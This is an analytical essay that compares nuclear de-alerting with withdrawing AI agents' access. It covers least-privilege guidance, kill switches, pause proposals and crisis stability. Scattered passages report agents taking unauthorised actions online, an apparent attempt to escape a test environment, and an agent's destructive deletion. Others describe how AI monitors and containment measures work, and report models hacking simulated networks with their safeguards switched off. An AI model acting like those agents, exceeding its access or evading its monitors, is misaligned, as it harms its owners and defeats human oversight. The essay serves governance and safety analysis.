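Governments that agree on little else about AI agree on limiting agents' access. Singapore's IMDA recommends least privilege for agents, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has told organisations not to let agents use administrator privileges. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the American civilian cyber-security agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and four counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. In a passage quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, the agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), also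 suggests that a repetitive task may not need an agent. Dropping a process of little value may be safer than automating it.

Bengio and colleagues write about tasks rather than hours of the day, but a stand-down follows from their rule, since an agent with nothing to do at night needs no permissions then. The rule is less helpful for an agent whose job is to wait, such as one a company keeps on call to repair overnight service failures. If that agent's task is to be ready, which is how a military planner would describe a missile on alert, least privilege would let it keep its access indefinitely, even while nothing is wrong.

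Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, accepts least privilege but argues that it doesn't account for how agents combine their permissions. An agent that can't read sensitive data may still be allowed to approve someone else's request to read it. Or an agent may write to a file that a second agent reads and acts on. Each permission looks harmless to a reviewer who checks them one at a time. Parisel would instead ask what an agent could bring about through all the other agents it can influence. The name "least autonomy" is a little confusing because it refers to how far an agent's permissions reach, not how often the agent must ask a person.

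Parisel measures that reach by arranging a company's resources in a tree. The whole company is at depth 0, and in a simple case its departments are at depth 1 and its teams at depth 2. For any two resources, let D be the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. The distance between them is 2^−(2D+1), which is 1/2 if they share only the company, 1/8 if they share a department and 1/32 if they share a team. Parisel then multiplies the distance by a factor between 1 and 2 that reflects how sensitive the resources are, and calls the result the "compositional blast radius". Each step down the tree divides the distance by four, while the factor can at most double it, so a pair of resources within one department can never score higher than a pair that spans two.

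One agent counts as influencing another if they have a point of contact and the stakes are high enough. The point of contact can be a resource that the first agent writes and the second reads, or a channel through which they exchange messages. For a shared resource, the stakes are the largest blast radius between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. The company decides how large that radius must be to count. An agent's effective autonomy then includes its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can reach through a chain of such links.

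The software company described earlier might withdraw its coding agent's production credentials but still let it write to a folder from which a second agent installs updates on the live service. The coding agent's effective autonomy may then hardly change. On this view, a stand-down has to cover connected agents together or cut the links between them.

Parisel says the theory measures what permissions would allow, not what agents have done or are likely to do. The worked example uses an illustrative company, so it doesn't show how many alarming links the method would find in a real one, or how many of them would matter. The method also starts from the permissions a company has on record, so it would probably have missed the stray key at PocketOS.

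### Letting agents work and relying on a fast stop

An agent waiting for permission is not doing the work its owner is paying for. This concern underlies the narrower argument that people should not have to approve too much of what agents do, though companies rarely cite it as a reason never to stand agents down.

American standards officials asked companies for advice on securing agents, and Bengio and colleagues summarise several of the replies. Microsoft argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity warned of approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests begin to approve them without reading them. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this by wearing reviewers down or by showing them summaries that look harmless. If they are right, a strict approval rule may protect the owner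 less than a looser one under which people review each request carefully.

Anthropic has also found that experienced users of its agents more often let an agent proceed without approval, but interrupt it more often too. They may have stopped approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something looks wrong. They may also interrupt more because agents left to themselves go wrong more often, and the frequency of interruptions does not show whether they came in time. According to Anthropic's safety report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, casual oversight gets harder as agents become more autonomous, and users have more reason to neglect it.

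The case for keeping agents running is strongest for those that defend computer systems. Bengio and colleagues report that new AI models have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent, and they call for tools that let defenders patch faster. Attackers can use capable models too. If an attacker's agent can exploit a flaw within minutes, a defender's agent that has to wait until morning for its credentials offers little protection. Bengio and colleagues do not draw this conclusion about stand-downs, but it follows fairly directly from what they report.

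People who would let agents keep their access propose containing mistakes with a monitor that does not rely on the agent's own account of its actions and a stop that the agent cannot disable. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework includes a "containment ladder". On the lower rungs, the owner limits how often the agent may use its tools or cuts it off from sensitive resources, and on the top rung, the owner shuts it down permanently. IMDA advises running the kill switch on a separate control system that the agent cannot reach.

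OpenAI and Anthropic built new monitors for their models in 2026, after agents under test took unauthorised actions on the internet. Nolan (2026) describes them in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI's system should alert its security staff within thirty minutes of detecting worrying activity, and it pauses the activity automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's system scans a model's actions as it works. If the model appears to be trying to escape its test environment, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

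Thirty minutes is quick for a security team, but the agent's deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. An owner who relies on stopping agents therefore also needs to block the worst actions in advance, as Anthropic's system tries to do, or be able to reverse them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, argue that stopping an agent is not enough without a way to undo what it has done. Google Cloud has suggested grouping an agent's actions so that its owner can reverse them together. This resembles Ford's approach to missiles, which was to leave the weapons as ready as they are and give people more time to catch a mistake.

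Developers can withhold access from agents and also monitor them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. People disagree about which to rely on when the two conflict. Someone who expects monitors to miss problems will accept that withholding access makes an agent slower. Someone who expects employees to grant permissions carelessly will put more work into ways to stop an agent. Bengio and colleagues favour a compromise they call graduated autonomy, in which owners relax the approval rules for agents that have proved reliable.

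### Slowing development together

Proposals for AI companies to slow down together predate the current generation of agents. Pausing schemes usually depend on tests. *Coordinated Pausing*, for example, proposes that developers halt work together when evaluations reveal dangerous capabilities. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom thought that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

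In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories say AI may soon be able to do AI research with little human help, and they see a real risk that capabilities will then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argue that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole field. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

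Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and the technology advances anyway.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the letter's wording. According to an early count quoted by thezvi, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of those at Google and its DeepMind laboratory.

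The letter was easier to sign because it asked for little. Dean Ball, who signed as an OpenAI employee, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter much too mild. Soares wrote that a bridge would be closed at once if engineers were arguing over whether its chance of collapse was modest or overwhelming. Soares also doubted that security measures or oversight would work against an AI that was improving itself.

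Pressure for a slowdown grew in September. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work. On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing for slower development. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed its general direction within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected that a slowdown would let less scrupulous rivals catch up, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start without waiting for the government. Amodei had already conceded part of this in his essay, arguing that American companies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones.

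Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out the two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

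Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had proposed this the week before, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. To calculate perplexity, one averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next, reverses the sign and takes the exponential. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and if it improved to one in five, its perplexity would fall to 5. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

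### Why a development pause is not a stand-down

OpenAI's proposed limits apply to what models are capable of, while a stand-down applies to what agents can access. A model's perplexity, for example, is the same whether it runs in a sealed sandbox or has access to a bank's systems. If every company accepted OpenAI's limits tomorrow, the agents already at work would keep all their access. A company could also withdraw its agents' credentials every night without delaying its next model. Although Altman and Brockman do not make the comparison, an agreed limit on capability is most like a treaty that restricts what nuclear weapons a country may build, while a stand-down is more like de-alerting the weapons it already has.

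People confuse the two partly because words like "pause" and "slowdown" fit both. They also confuse what the open letter asks for. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories do not call for a stop or a pause, and thezvi complains that opponents ignore the difference between preparing to slow down and slowing down now. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in August and September 2026 added to the confusion. The companies suspended some training in response to agents misbehaving, but that alone does not affect an agent that a customer is already running.

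Standing down agents also partly overlaps with pausing AI development. The letter is about "automated AI development", in which agents do much of the work of producing the next model. AI companies already deploy those agents internally, with access to their code and computers. Standing them down would both limit the harm they could do and slow development. Standing down an agent that books travel or repairs a shop's website would only limit the harm it could do.

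### Lessons that others have drawn from nuclear history

Several groups have looked to nuclear history for guidance on AI, most of them to study how governments control a dangerous technology or how to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records a February meeting of more than 60 specialists from government, industry and research, who found the comparison "informative and incomplete". Both technologies have attracted enormous investment, have civilian and military uses, and could set off an arms race. But governments built the bomb and kept control of it, while private companies are building AI for commercial reasons. The effects of nuclear weapons are also fairly well understood, and those of AI are not.

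The participants doubted that anyone could create an AI counterpart to the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and preferred to build up small agreements and shared norms. The Federation also recommended "firebreaks" within the military, so that an AI tool brought in for maintenance or logistics could not come to be used in launch decisions without a new review and authorisation. This resembles Bengio and colleagues' rule that an agent's access should not grow without authorisation.

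Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote an essay for the meeting on which lessons to take from the nuclear age and which to reject. Panda thinks organisations deserve as much attention as technology. The worst moments of the Cold War, including the Cuban missile crisis, came largely from misperception, poor communication and bad incentives. An AI company might have a well-designed model and still cause a disaster because it rushed the testing. Panda also recommends something like the vetting the United States gives people who handle nuclear weapons.

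Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, rely on the comparison more heavily. Their paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, presents nuclear arms control as the longest record of hostile superpowers making agreements that each could check. They admit that inspectors have no comparable way to check an AI system, and suggest that countries begin by sharing information about their military research. They also discuss a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which any state that tried to dominate AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

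A separate literature deals with AI in nuclear forces. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covers AI in nuclear command and communications, its effect on a country's ability to retaliate, and human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This work is about keeping AI from making nuclear war more likely and has little to do with how a company should manage its agents.

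Critics tend to reject particular comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, not all of them. Panda mainly disputes the idea that computing power is the new plutonium. Inspectors can say in advance roughly how much enriched uranium or plutonium is enough to worry about, but nobody can give an equivalent figure for computing power, because the danger of an AI system also depends on its data, training methods and design. Panda adds that AI may never have a single event like Hiroshima that marks its arrival, and may spread gradually, as electricity did. Fujimoto and Benz also report an objection from Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison that AI changes much faster than nuclear weapons did, so the technology may have moved on before diplomats finish negotiating.

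Nobody appears to have applied de-alerting itself to AI agents. At the February meeting, the closest anyone came was a panellist's argument that responding slowly to a nuclear escalation can be useful because it leaves time for diplomacy. Advocates of de-alerting make the same argument, but the panellist was worried about AI speeding up nuclear decisions, not about how quickly an agent should be able to change a company's database.

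A company can withdraw an agent's credential without measuring computing power or waiting for a treaty, so some of the usual objections to the nuclear comparison have little force here. Private ownership is a bigger difference. The two big nuclear powers watch each other's missiles, but thousands of companies run agents mostly to get work done, and many could stand one down without worrying about what a rival's agents were doing. Agents also change much faster than de-alerted missiles. A company may replace the model inside its agent several times in a year, and a restriction that worked on the old model may not work on the new one.

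## Crisis stability: whether a rush back to readiness is worse than staying ready

The most common objection to de-alerting, which the Obama administration raised in 2010, is that a rush to re-alert in a crisis could tempt one side to attack. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when both fear war. Opponents of de-alerting think it would reduce crisis stability.

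### How the race would run

Suppose two countries store their warheads away from their missiles, and refitting them would take several days. The countries quarrel over a third, war begins to look possible, and one government starts moving its warheads back to the silos as a precaution. The other sees the convoys in satellite photographs and cannot tell whether they are a precaution or preparation for an attack. If it does nothing, it will soon face an armed opponent while its own missiles sit without warheads in silos whose positions the opponent knows. So it sends out convoys too, and the first government takes them as confirmation of its fears. If either side gets a few missiles ready well before the other, it can try to destroy the other's force on the ground, and it may feel that it has to because the chance will be gone in a few days.

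A rush back to readiness can lead to war even if neither side wants one. The economist Thomas Schelling described this logic in 1960 as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

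Schelling later applied similar reasoning to a world that had abolished nuclear weapons but remembered how to build them. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, treats such a world as an extreme case of de-alerting and quotes Schelling's prediction that in it "the urge to preempt would dominate". Kenneth Waltz agreed that the temptation to move first would return. Michael Mazarr, who edited a book on dismantled arsenals, replied that countries were highly unlikely to adopt a doctrine of launching weapons as soon as they reassembled them. Ford finds this reassurance odd, because advocates of de-alerting put little trust in declared doctrine about launch on warning.

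The usual precedent for a rush back to readiness is the summer of 1914. Germany's Schlieffen plan required its army to win its objectives before the larger Russian army had finished its slow mobilisation. Once Russia began calling up troops, German leaders believed that each day of waiting reduced their advantage, so a decision to mobilise was close to a decision to go to war.

Kristensen and McKinzie think opponents of de-alerting exaggerate the danger, but they describe a case in which Russia, as its missiles came back on alert, would have a strong incentive to strike American submarine bases at once, because a few warheads could destroy many weapons still in port.

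### Ten missiles a side

To test whether striking first would make sense, Kristensen and McKinzie imagine two countries, Red and Blue. Each has ten off-alert missiles in silos, with ten warheads on each missile. In a crisis, both rush to put their missiles back on alert. Blue gets ahead and fires two missiles, which gives it two warheads for each of Red's ten silos. Each pair of warheads has a 95 per cent chance of destroying the missile it targets, so Blue's chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. That leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of Red's missiles survives, and its ten warheads could destroy ten of Blue's cities. Kristensen and McKinzie consider this an unacceptable risk for the attacker, even though Blue would still have eighty warheads.

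How bad the bet is depends on Blue's alternative to attacking. Let G be what Blue gains if it disarms Red completely, and L what it loses if Red retaliates. If the alternative is peace, attacking is worthwhile only when 0.6G is greater than 0.4L, so G must exceed about two-thirds of L. Hardly anything governments quarrel over is worth two-thirds of ten cities, so on this comparison the example supports de-alerting.

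In a crisis, however, Blue may not expect peace if it waits. Suppose it puts the probability that Red will attack first at q, and its loss from such an attack would be M. Waiting then has an expected loss of qM, and attacking looks better whenever 0.4L − 0.6G is less than qM. Even if Blue wants nothing from a war (G is zero), and being attacked first would be as bad for it as retaliation (M equals L), it does better to attack once it puts the probability of a Red attack above 40 per cent. If being attacked first would be twice as bad as retaliation, because Red would have more warheads left to use, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Red can do the same calculation, and because each side knows this, each raises its estimate of the probability that the other will attack. Kristensen and McKinzie do not take their example this far, but with these additions it reproduces the problem of the householder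 and the burglar.

The 40 per cent figure also assumes that each missile survives or is destroyed independently of the others, but in practice failures often have a common cause. If Blue's attack cut Red's communications, a surviving missile might never receive an order to fire. But Blue's missiles might instead share an undetected fault that made most of them miss. In the extreme case, Red's ten missiles either all survive or are all destroyed, and the chance that any survive falls from 40 per cent to 5 per cent. Attacking would then be better than peace if G were more than about a nineteenth of L. But L would also be larger, because if the missiles survived, Blue would face a hundred warheads instead of ten. On average, half a missile survives either way. A government that feared losing ten cities about as much as losing a hundred would be much more tempted to attack in the extreme case.

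Most of the trouble in the example comes from putting ten warheads on each missile, which lets Blue attack Red's whole force as soon as a fifth of its own is ready. If each missile carried one warhead, Blue would need all ten ready and could aim only one warhead at each silo. A silo that survives two warheads 5 per cent of the time survives one about 22 per cent of the time, since 0.22 squared is roughly 0.05. The chance that at least one of Red's missiles survived would rise to 92 per cent, and Blue would have no missiles left. This is a small example of Kristensen and McKinzie's claim that vulnerable, de-alerted weapons can add up to a stable force.

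The example also complicates timing equivalence, Karas's condition that both sides should need about the same time to re-alert. With ten warheads on each missile, the dangerous moment comes when one side has its first two missiles ready and the other has none. A country that is slower overall might still reach that point first, so it is not enough for both to finish on the same day. With one warhead on each missile, a one-day lead matters much less. Equal times would not guarantee equal forces either. In 2012 the United States had many reserve warheads that it could add to its missiles and Russia had few if any, so both could have re-alerted within a week and ended up with less equal forces than they began with.

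### Models of the real arsenals

Kristensen and McKinzie also modelled the American and Russian forces of 2012. Under the same assumption of two attacking warheads per silo, they estimated that 37 Russian or 88 American silo warheads would survive if everything were off alert. They judged a Russian silo a quarter as likely to survive as an American one, based partly on Soviet records, now at Stanford, of how accurate Russian missiles were. Using Pentagon software, they estimated that 37 warheads of 300 kilotons each would cause 115 million casualties if they hit American cities.

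The 37 is an average. Russia put as many warheads as it could on each silo missile, so surviving warheads would come in clumps, and the actual number might be well below or well above 37. Even a quarter of 37 would cause a catastrophe without precedent. The estimate is therefore strong evidence that a surprise attack in peacetime would be suicidal, but weaker evidence about a re-alerting race, in which a frightened government would weigh 37 warheads against the much larger number it expected to receive if it waited.

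A different group set out to design forces that would not race back to readiness. Blair, Esin and colleagues (2010) argued that the United States and Russia could make much deeper cuts and lower their readiness to launch while still deterring each other. *One Hundred Nuclear Wars* (Blair, Esin and colleagues, 2011) tested the idea with Monte Carlo models, which simulate an exchange many times and let chance decide the outcome of each attack. The study divided each country's weapons into two echelons. The first was silo missiles with one warhead each, which crews could ready in hours. The second was submarines, truck-mounted missiles and missiles with several warheads, which took days to weeks. In the models, enough of the first echelon would survive an attack to deter it, provided that neither side had too many missile defence interceptors. The second echelon strengthened the result.

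The division deals fairly well with the problem of the first two missiles. The weapons that come back soonest are the least suited to a disarming strike, because the attacker has to use at least one warhead to destroy one. The weapons that could each destroy several missiles come back last. The division would also mean replacing or rebuilding much of both countries' arsenals, since Russia in particular relied on silo missiles with many warheads.

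Opponents of de-alerting have published little to counter these models. Kristensen and McKinzie reviewed many studies by government agencies, contractors and private groups, and found that almost none worked through the crisis they warned about, and that any that did appeared to be secret. When the two asked for an American military study of about a hundred de-alerting ideas, the government said it had no such document. The public calculations therefore favour de-alerting, but advocates did nearly all of them, and McKinzie worked on both the 2011 and the 2012 models. The models also count surviving weapons, which is easier than predicting how a president would interpret a convoy.

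### Whether staying ready avoids the race

The advocates' best reply is that the race already exists. Both countries plan to bring more weapons to readiness in a crisis, which planners call force generation. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that only about a third of each country's strategic warheads were on alert in 2012. In a crisis, the United States would send the rest of its missile submarines to sea, arm its bombers and scatter them to other airfields, and perhaps load reserve warheads onto its missiles. In July 2012 General Robert Kehler, then head of Strategic Command, described the planned new submarines as a force "that we could surge in a crisis". Much of this activity would be visible to satellites, which is why Kristensen and McKinzie call the re-alerting race a straw man.

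When the United States found Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, it put more weapons on alert, dispersed its bombers, and sent out submarines and nuclear-armed warships. Kristensen and McKinzie cite the crisis as a warning because these steps left national leaders much less time to decide. But neither side struck, so an opponent of de-alerting could also cite it as evidence that raising readiness from an already high level is survivable.

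The reply shows that staying ready fails to prevent a race, but not that a race from zero is no worse. Today a country that readied its forces faster would still face about 900 alert warheads on the other side, which could launch before its own arrived. Blair once expected that, as countries rebuilt dismantled arsenals, forces already back on alert, "combined with invulnerable inactive weapons", would steady the later stages. Ford calls this an astonishing concession from the leading advocate of de-alerting, since if alert weapons steady a crisis it seems foolish to stand them down. The criticism is half right, because Blair was also relying on inactive weapons that nobody could destroy. A submarine safe at sea could help steady a crisis without being on alert, even if its missiles needed a day's work before they could fire.

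Wright (2016), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Myth of the “Re-Alerting Race”*, concludes that the United States need not race to put its missiles back on alert. Its submarines deter an attack whatever happens to the silos, and alert silo missiles only make a mistaken launch more likely. So a president who had taken the silo missiles off alert should leave them off throughout the crisis. This seems right for a country with secure submarines, as long as the president keeps to that decision under pressure and does not also want the missiles to destroy enemy forces. It would have been poor advice for Russia in the 1990s, when it had only two submarines on patrol.

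Returning to readiness is also less threatening if it begins with protecting the weapons. Karas points out that a submarine leaving port, a missile truck driving into the forest or a bomber taking off to escape attack makes a force harder to destroy and creates no pressure to fire. Two countries that hid their weapons before arming them would remove much of the temptation to strike early. But they might still alarm each other. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 1995 that dispersing nuclear delivery systems can send a "forceful message" about the will to use them.

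De-alerting offers time in return. Karas, who doubted most de-alerting measures, accepted that short deadlines make errors more likely and harder to correct. Kristensen and McKinzie would much rather have a race back to readiness that takes three months than one that takes three hours. In a three-month race, a radar report of incoming missiles on the tenth day would be hard to believe, and there would be time to check it.

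Slow mobilisation did not prevent war in the summer of 1914, because the German plan depended on exploiting it. *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time* (Ford, 2010) observes that opponents of de-alerting also want leaders to have more time, but look at a longer period. They fear the early, hasty decisions that the British government warned of in 1998. A long race back to readiness is safer than a short one if neither side can finish far ahead and both use the time to talk. Two countries with submarines at sea can plausibly hope for this, but the opponents' fear is reasonable for countries whose whole force sits in known silos with many warheads on each missile.

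### Who profits when an agent is slow

A re-alerting race can occur only if one side gains from the other's delay and sees the other's return to readiness as a threat. Neither the literature on nuclear weapons nor the literature on AI agents applies this test to agents, so applying it here requires inference, and the results for agents differ a great deal.

Neither condition applies to ordinary office and coding agents. When the software company withdraws its coding agent's production credentials at six in the evening, no rival is waiting to attack while the agent can't install updates. Nobody outside the company notices when the engineers reissue the credentials at nine. The company loses only some overnight work, and it may even be safer than before, because cancelled credentials, unlike warheads in a central store, are not a tempting target.

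If the live service fails at midnight, tired engineers may still restore the agent's access without much thought and add a little more than it had before. An attacker could stage a failure to cause this. But this risk resembles the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 more than a race back to readiness, and the remedy is a careful procedure for restoring access. The risk does not justify leaving the agent with its credentials every night.

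Agents that defend computer networks are different because they have an adversary. Such an agent might look for intruders, disconnect an infected machine or install an urgent patch. An attacker who learned that the agent stood down at six could wait until then to attack.

Yet the second ingredient is still missing. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service doesn't fear that the restored agent will destroy the attacker's computers, and it was going to attack anyway. The closest equivalent to a pre-emptive strike would come from an intruder already inside the network who saw the defences returning and hurried to steal or encrypt whatever was within reach. But the defender can usually restore the agent without provoking anybody. The older worry from the nuclear dispute, about being caught unready, still applies, and its importance depends on how fast attackers are.

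### How much a slow defence now costs

Attackers with the best AI models have become fast. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models, reports a test of this kind of attack in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. It has strong security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

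According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

In April, AISI had reported on an easier network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a person an estimated twenty hours or so. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. Within eight months, frontier models went from occasional success against a small, poorly defended network to complete success against a hardened one.

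AI cyber capability had already grown faster than the institute forecast. The institute estimates the length of cyber task that a model can finish with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that pace too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

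The December test favoured the attacker in several ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work, a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. Because of that last condition, the result is a rather good guide to what could happen at a company that has stood its defenders down, but a poor one for a company whose defenders are active. The fastest run took just over a third of the fifteen hours between six in the evening and nine in the morning.

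Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped the institute design its harder networks, reacted the same day. It wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the NCSC wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours.

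Advice to repair flaws within hours affects stand-downs, including those of agents not usually considered defensive. If someone publishes a serious flaw at eight in the evening, the coding agent that could install the repair won't have its credentials back until nine the next morning. It counts as a defence agent that night, so a company that stands it down needs a person on call who can restore it or install the repair by hand.

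Timing equivalence has a counterpart here. The defender needs to notice the intrusion and restore its agent before the intruder has done serious harm, even if the attacker can ready another agent faster. Suppose a monitor raises the alarm after an hour and an engineer takes thirty minutes to restore the agent's powers. An attacker moving at the pace of the fastest December run would still be nearly four hours from finishing. But if the agent was itself the monitor, and stood down along with everything else, nobody would raise the alarm.

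So a defence agent should probably keep some of its powers overnight and lose others. It can still watch the network, which is nearly harmless, and disconnect a suspicious machine, which is usually easy to reverse. Deleting files or rewriting the access rules for the whole company can wait for a person. The old American bomber alert, in which crews could take off at once but needed further orders to attack, is a closer model than the silo missile. The other half of the NCSC's advice, disconnecting systems from the internet at night, also helps because it gives an attacker fewer ways in, so defenders can respond more slowly.

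These results may soon be out of date, and the change would favour attackers. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold. A company that decided in April that its defence agents could safely respond slowly at night would have had good reason to change its mind by December.

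### Military agents and rival companies

The nuclear objection applies most fully to military agents, such as those that might direct drones or coordinate air defences. A state that stood its agents down while its opponent did not could lose aircraft, radars or territory before it restored the agents. If both had stood down, either might see the other's restoration as preparation for an attack and rush to restore its own agents. There is no known case of such a race between military agents, so there is no precedent for judging how one would go.

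A race to return autonomous agents to readiness could in some respects be worse than a nuclear one. Kristensen and McKinzie prefer a race of three months because it leaves time to think, but a commander might restore an agent's permissions in seconds, which leaves neither side time to talk. An opponent who knew this might assume the agents were always ready. To get the benefit of de-alerting, the two states would have to build in a real delay, for instance by keeping drones unarmed or in storage, but they would then face the nuclear problem of which side becomes ready first.

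They might also solve it as nuclear states do, by relying on other forces. The United States can accept silo missiles that are slow to launch because it has submarines, and a state could accept military agents that are slow to return to readiness if its people and ordinary weapons could hold off an attack without them. A state that had replaced its radar operators and pilots with agents would have no such reserve and would be reluctant to stand any of them down. Karas's distinction between protecting a weapon and preparing to fire it may also be useful. Agents that only detect an attack or move equipment out of danger threaten an opponent less than agents that choose targets.

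Competing companies meet half the test. A firm whose sales agents stop at six may lose orders to a rival whose agents work all night, but the rival can't use the night to stop the firm from opening in the morning. The losses build up gradually, and the firm can end them at any time by restoring its agents. Neither company ever has to strike to avoid being destroyed, though ordinary competitive pressure may well be enough to keep agents running.

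Financial trading comes closer to such a moment. If a trader's agent stops while its offers to buy and sell remain in the market, faster traders can accept any that are out of date, and the losses may come within seconds. The trader can avoid this by withdrawing the offers before standing the agent down.

The hardest commercial case is AI companies whose agents do AI research. If each advance speeds up the next, a company that keeps its agents working may gain a lead that its rivals never close, and news that one company had restarted would alarm the rest. Waltz predicted that countries with dismantled nuclear arsenals would "worry incessantly" about falling behind in how fast they could rebuild them. Companies that agreed to stand down their research agents would have the same worry about restarting, so each would have a reason to keep its computers, data and staff ready. They would need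 to agree on how long a restart should take as well as when to stop.

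## Verification: how others can tell that a stand-down is real

A government that takes its missiles off alert usually hopes that its adversary will notice and do the same. Edward Warner, an assistant secretary of defense, told a Senate hearing on nuclear deterrence in April 1999 why the Pentagon thought this would be difficult (Warner, 1999, *Statement of the Honorable Edward L. Warner, III*). In testimony quoted by Kristensen and McKinzie, he said the Pentagon had studied a number of de-alerting options and found many of them "not verifiable, an essential requirement for increased strategic stability". It thought it could verify others, such as removing warheads from missiles, but considered them highly destabilising, because steps to re-alert the missiles in a crisis could "very easily set off a dangerous chain of events".

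The two objections to de-alerting, that it cannot be verified and that it could lead to a race to re-alert, both depend on how visible the change is. Satellites can detect crews taking warheads off missiles because the work is heavy and slow, but an adversary would also see the warheads going back and might race to re-alert its own. A submarine crew could change its launch routine without anyone ashore noticing, so returning to alert would not start a race, but nobody outside could tell whether the submarine had ever been off alert.

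### A promise and a parked bomber

The 1994 agreement to de-target missiles was very hard to verify. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced in Moscow that by 30 May they would stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries. From then on, according to the text in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), neither country would "operate nuclear forces, day-to-day, in a manner that presumes they are adversaries". Under the agreement, three of the four American missile types held no target data, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The fourth, the Minuteman III, had an older computer that required a target at all times, so crews aimed the missile at an area of ocean.

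The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* noted that neither government let outside observers confirm the change, but still said it made an accidental nuclear war less likely. The change could help if a technical fault launched a missile, which might then land in the sea. But it would not help if a president ordered a launch because of a false alarm, since the crews would load the real targets first, which takes only minutes.

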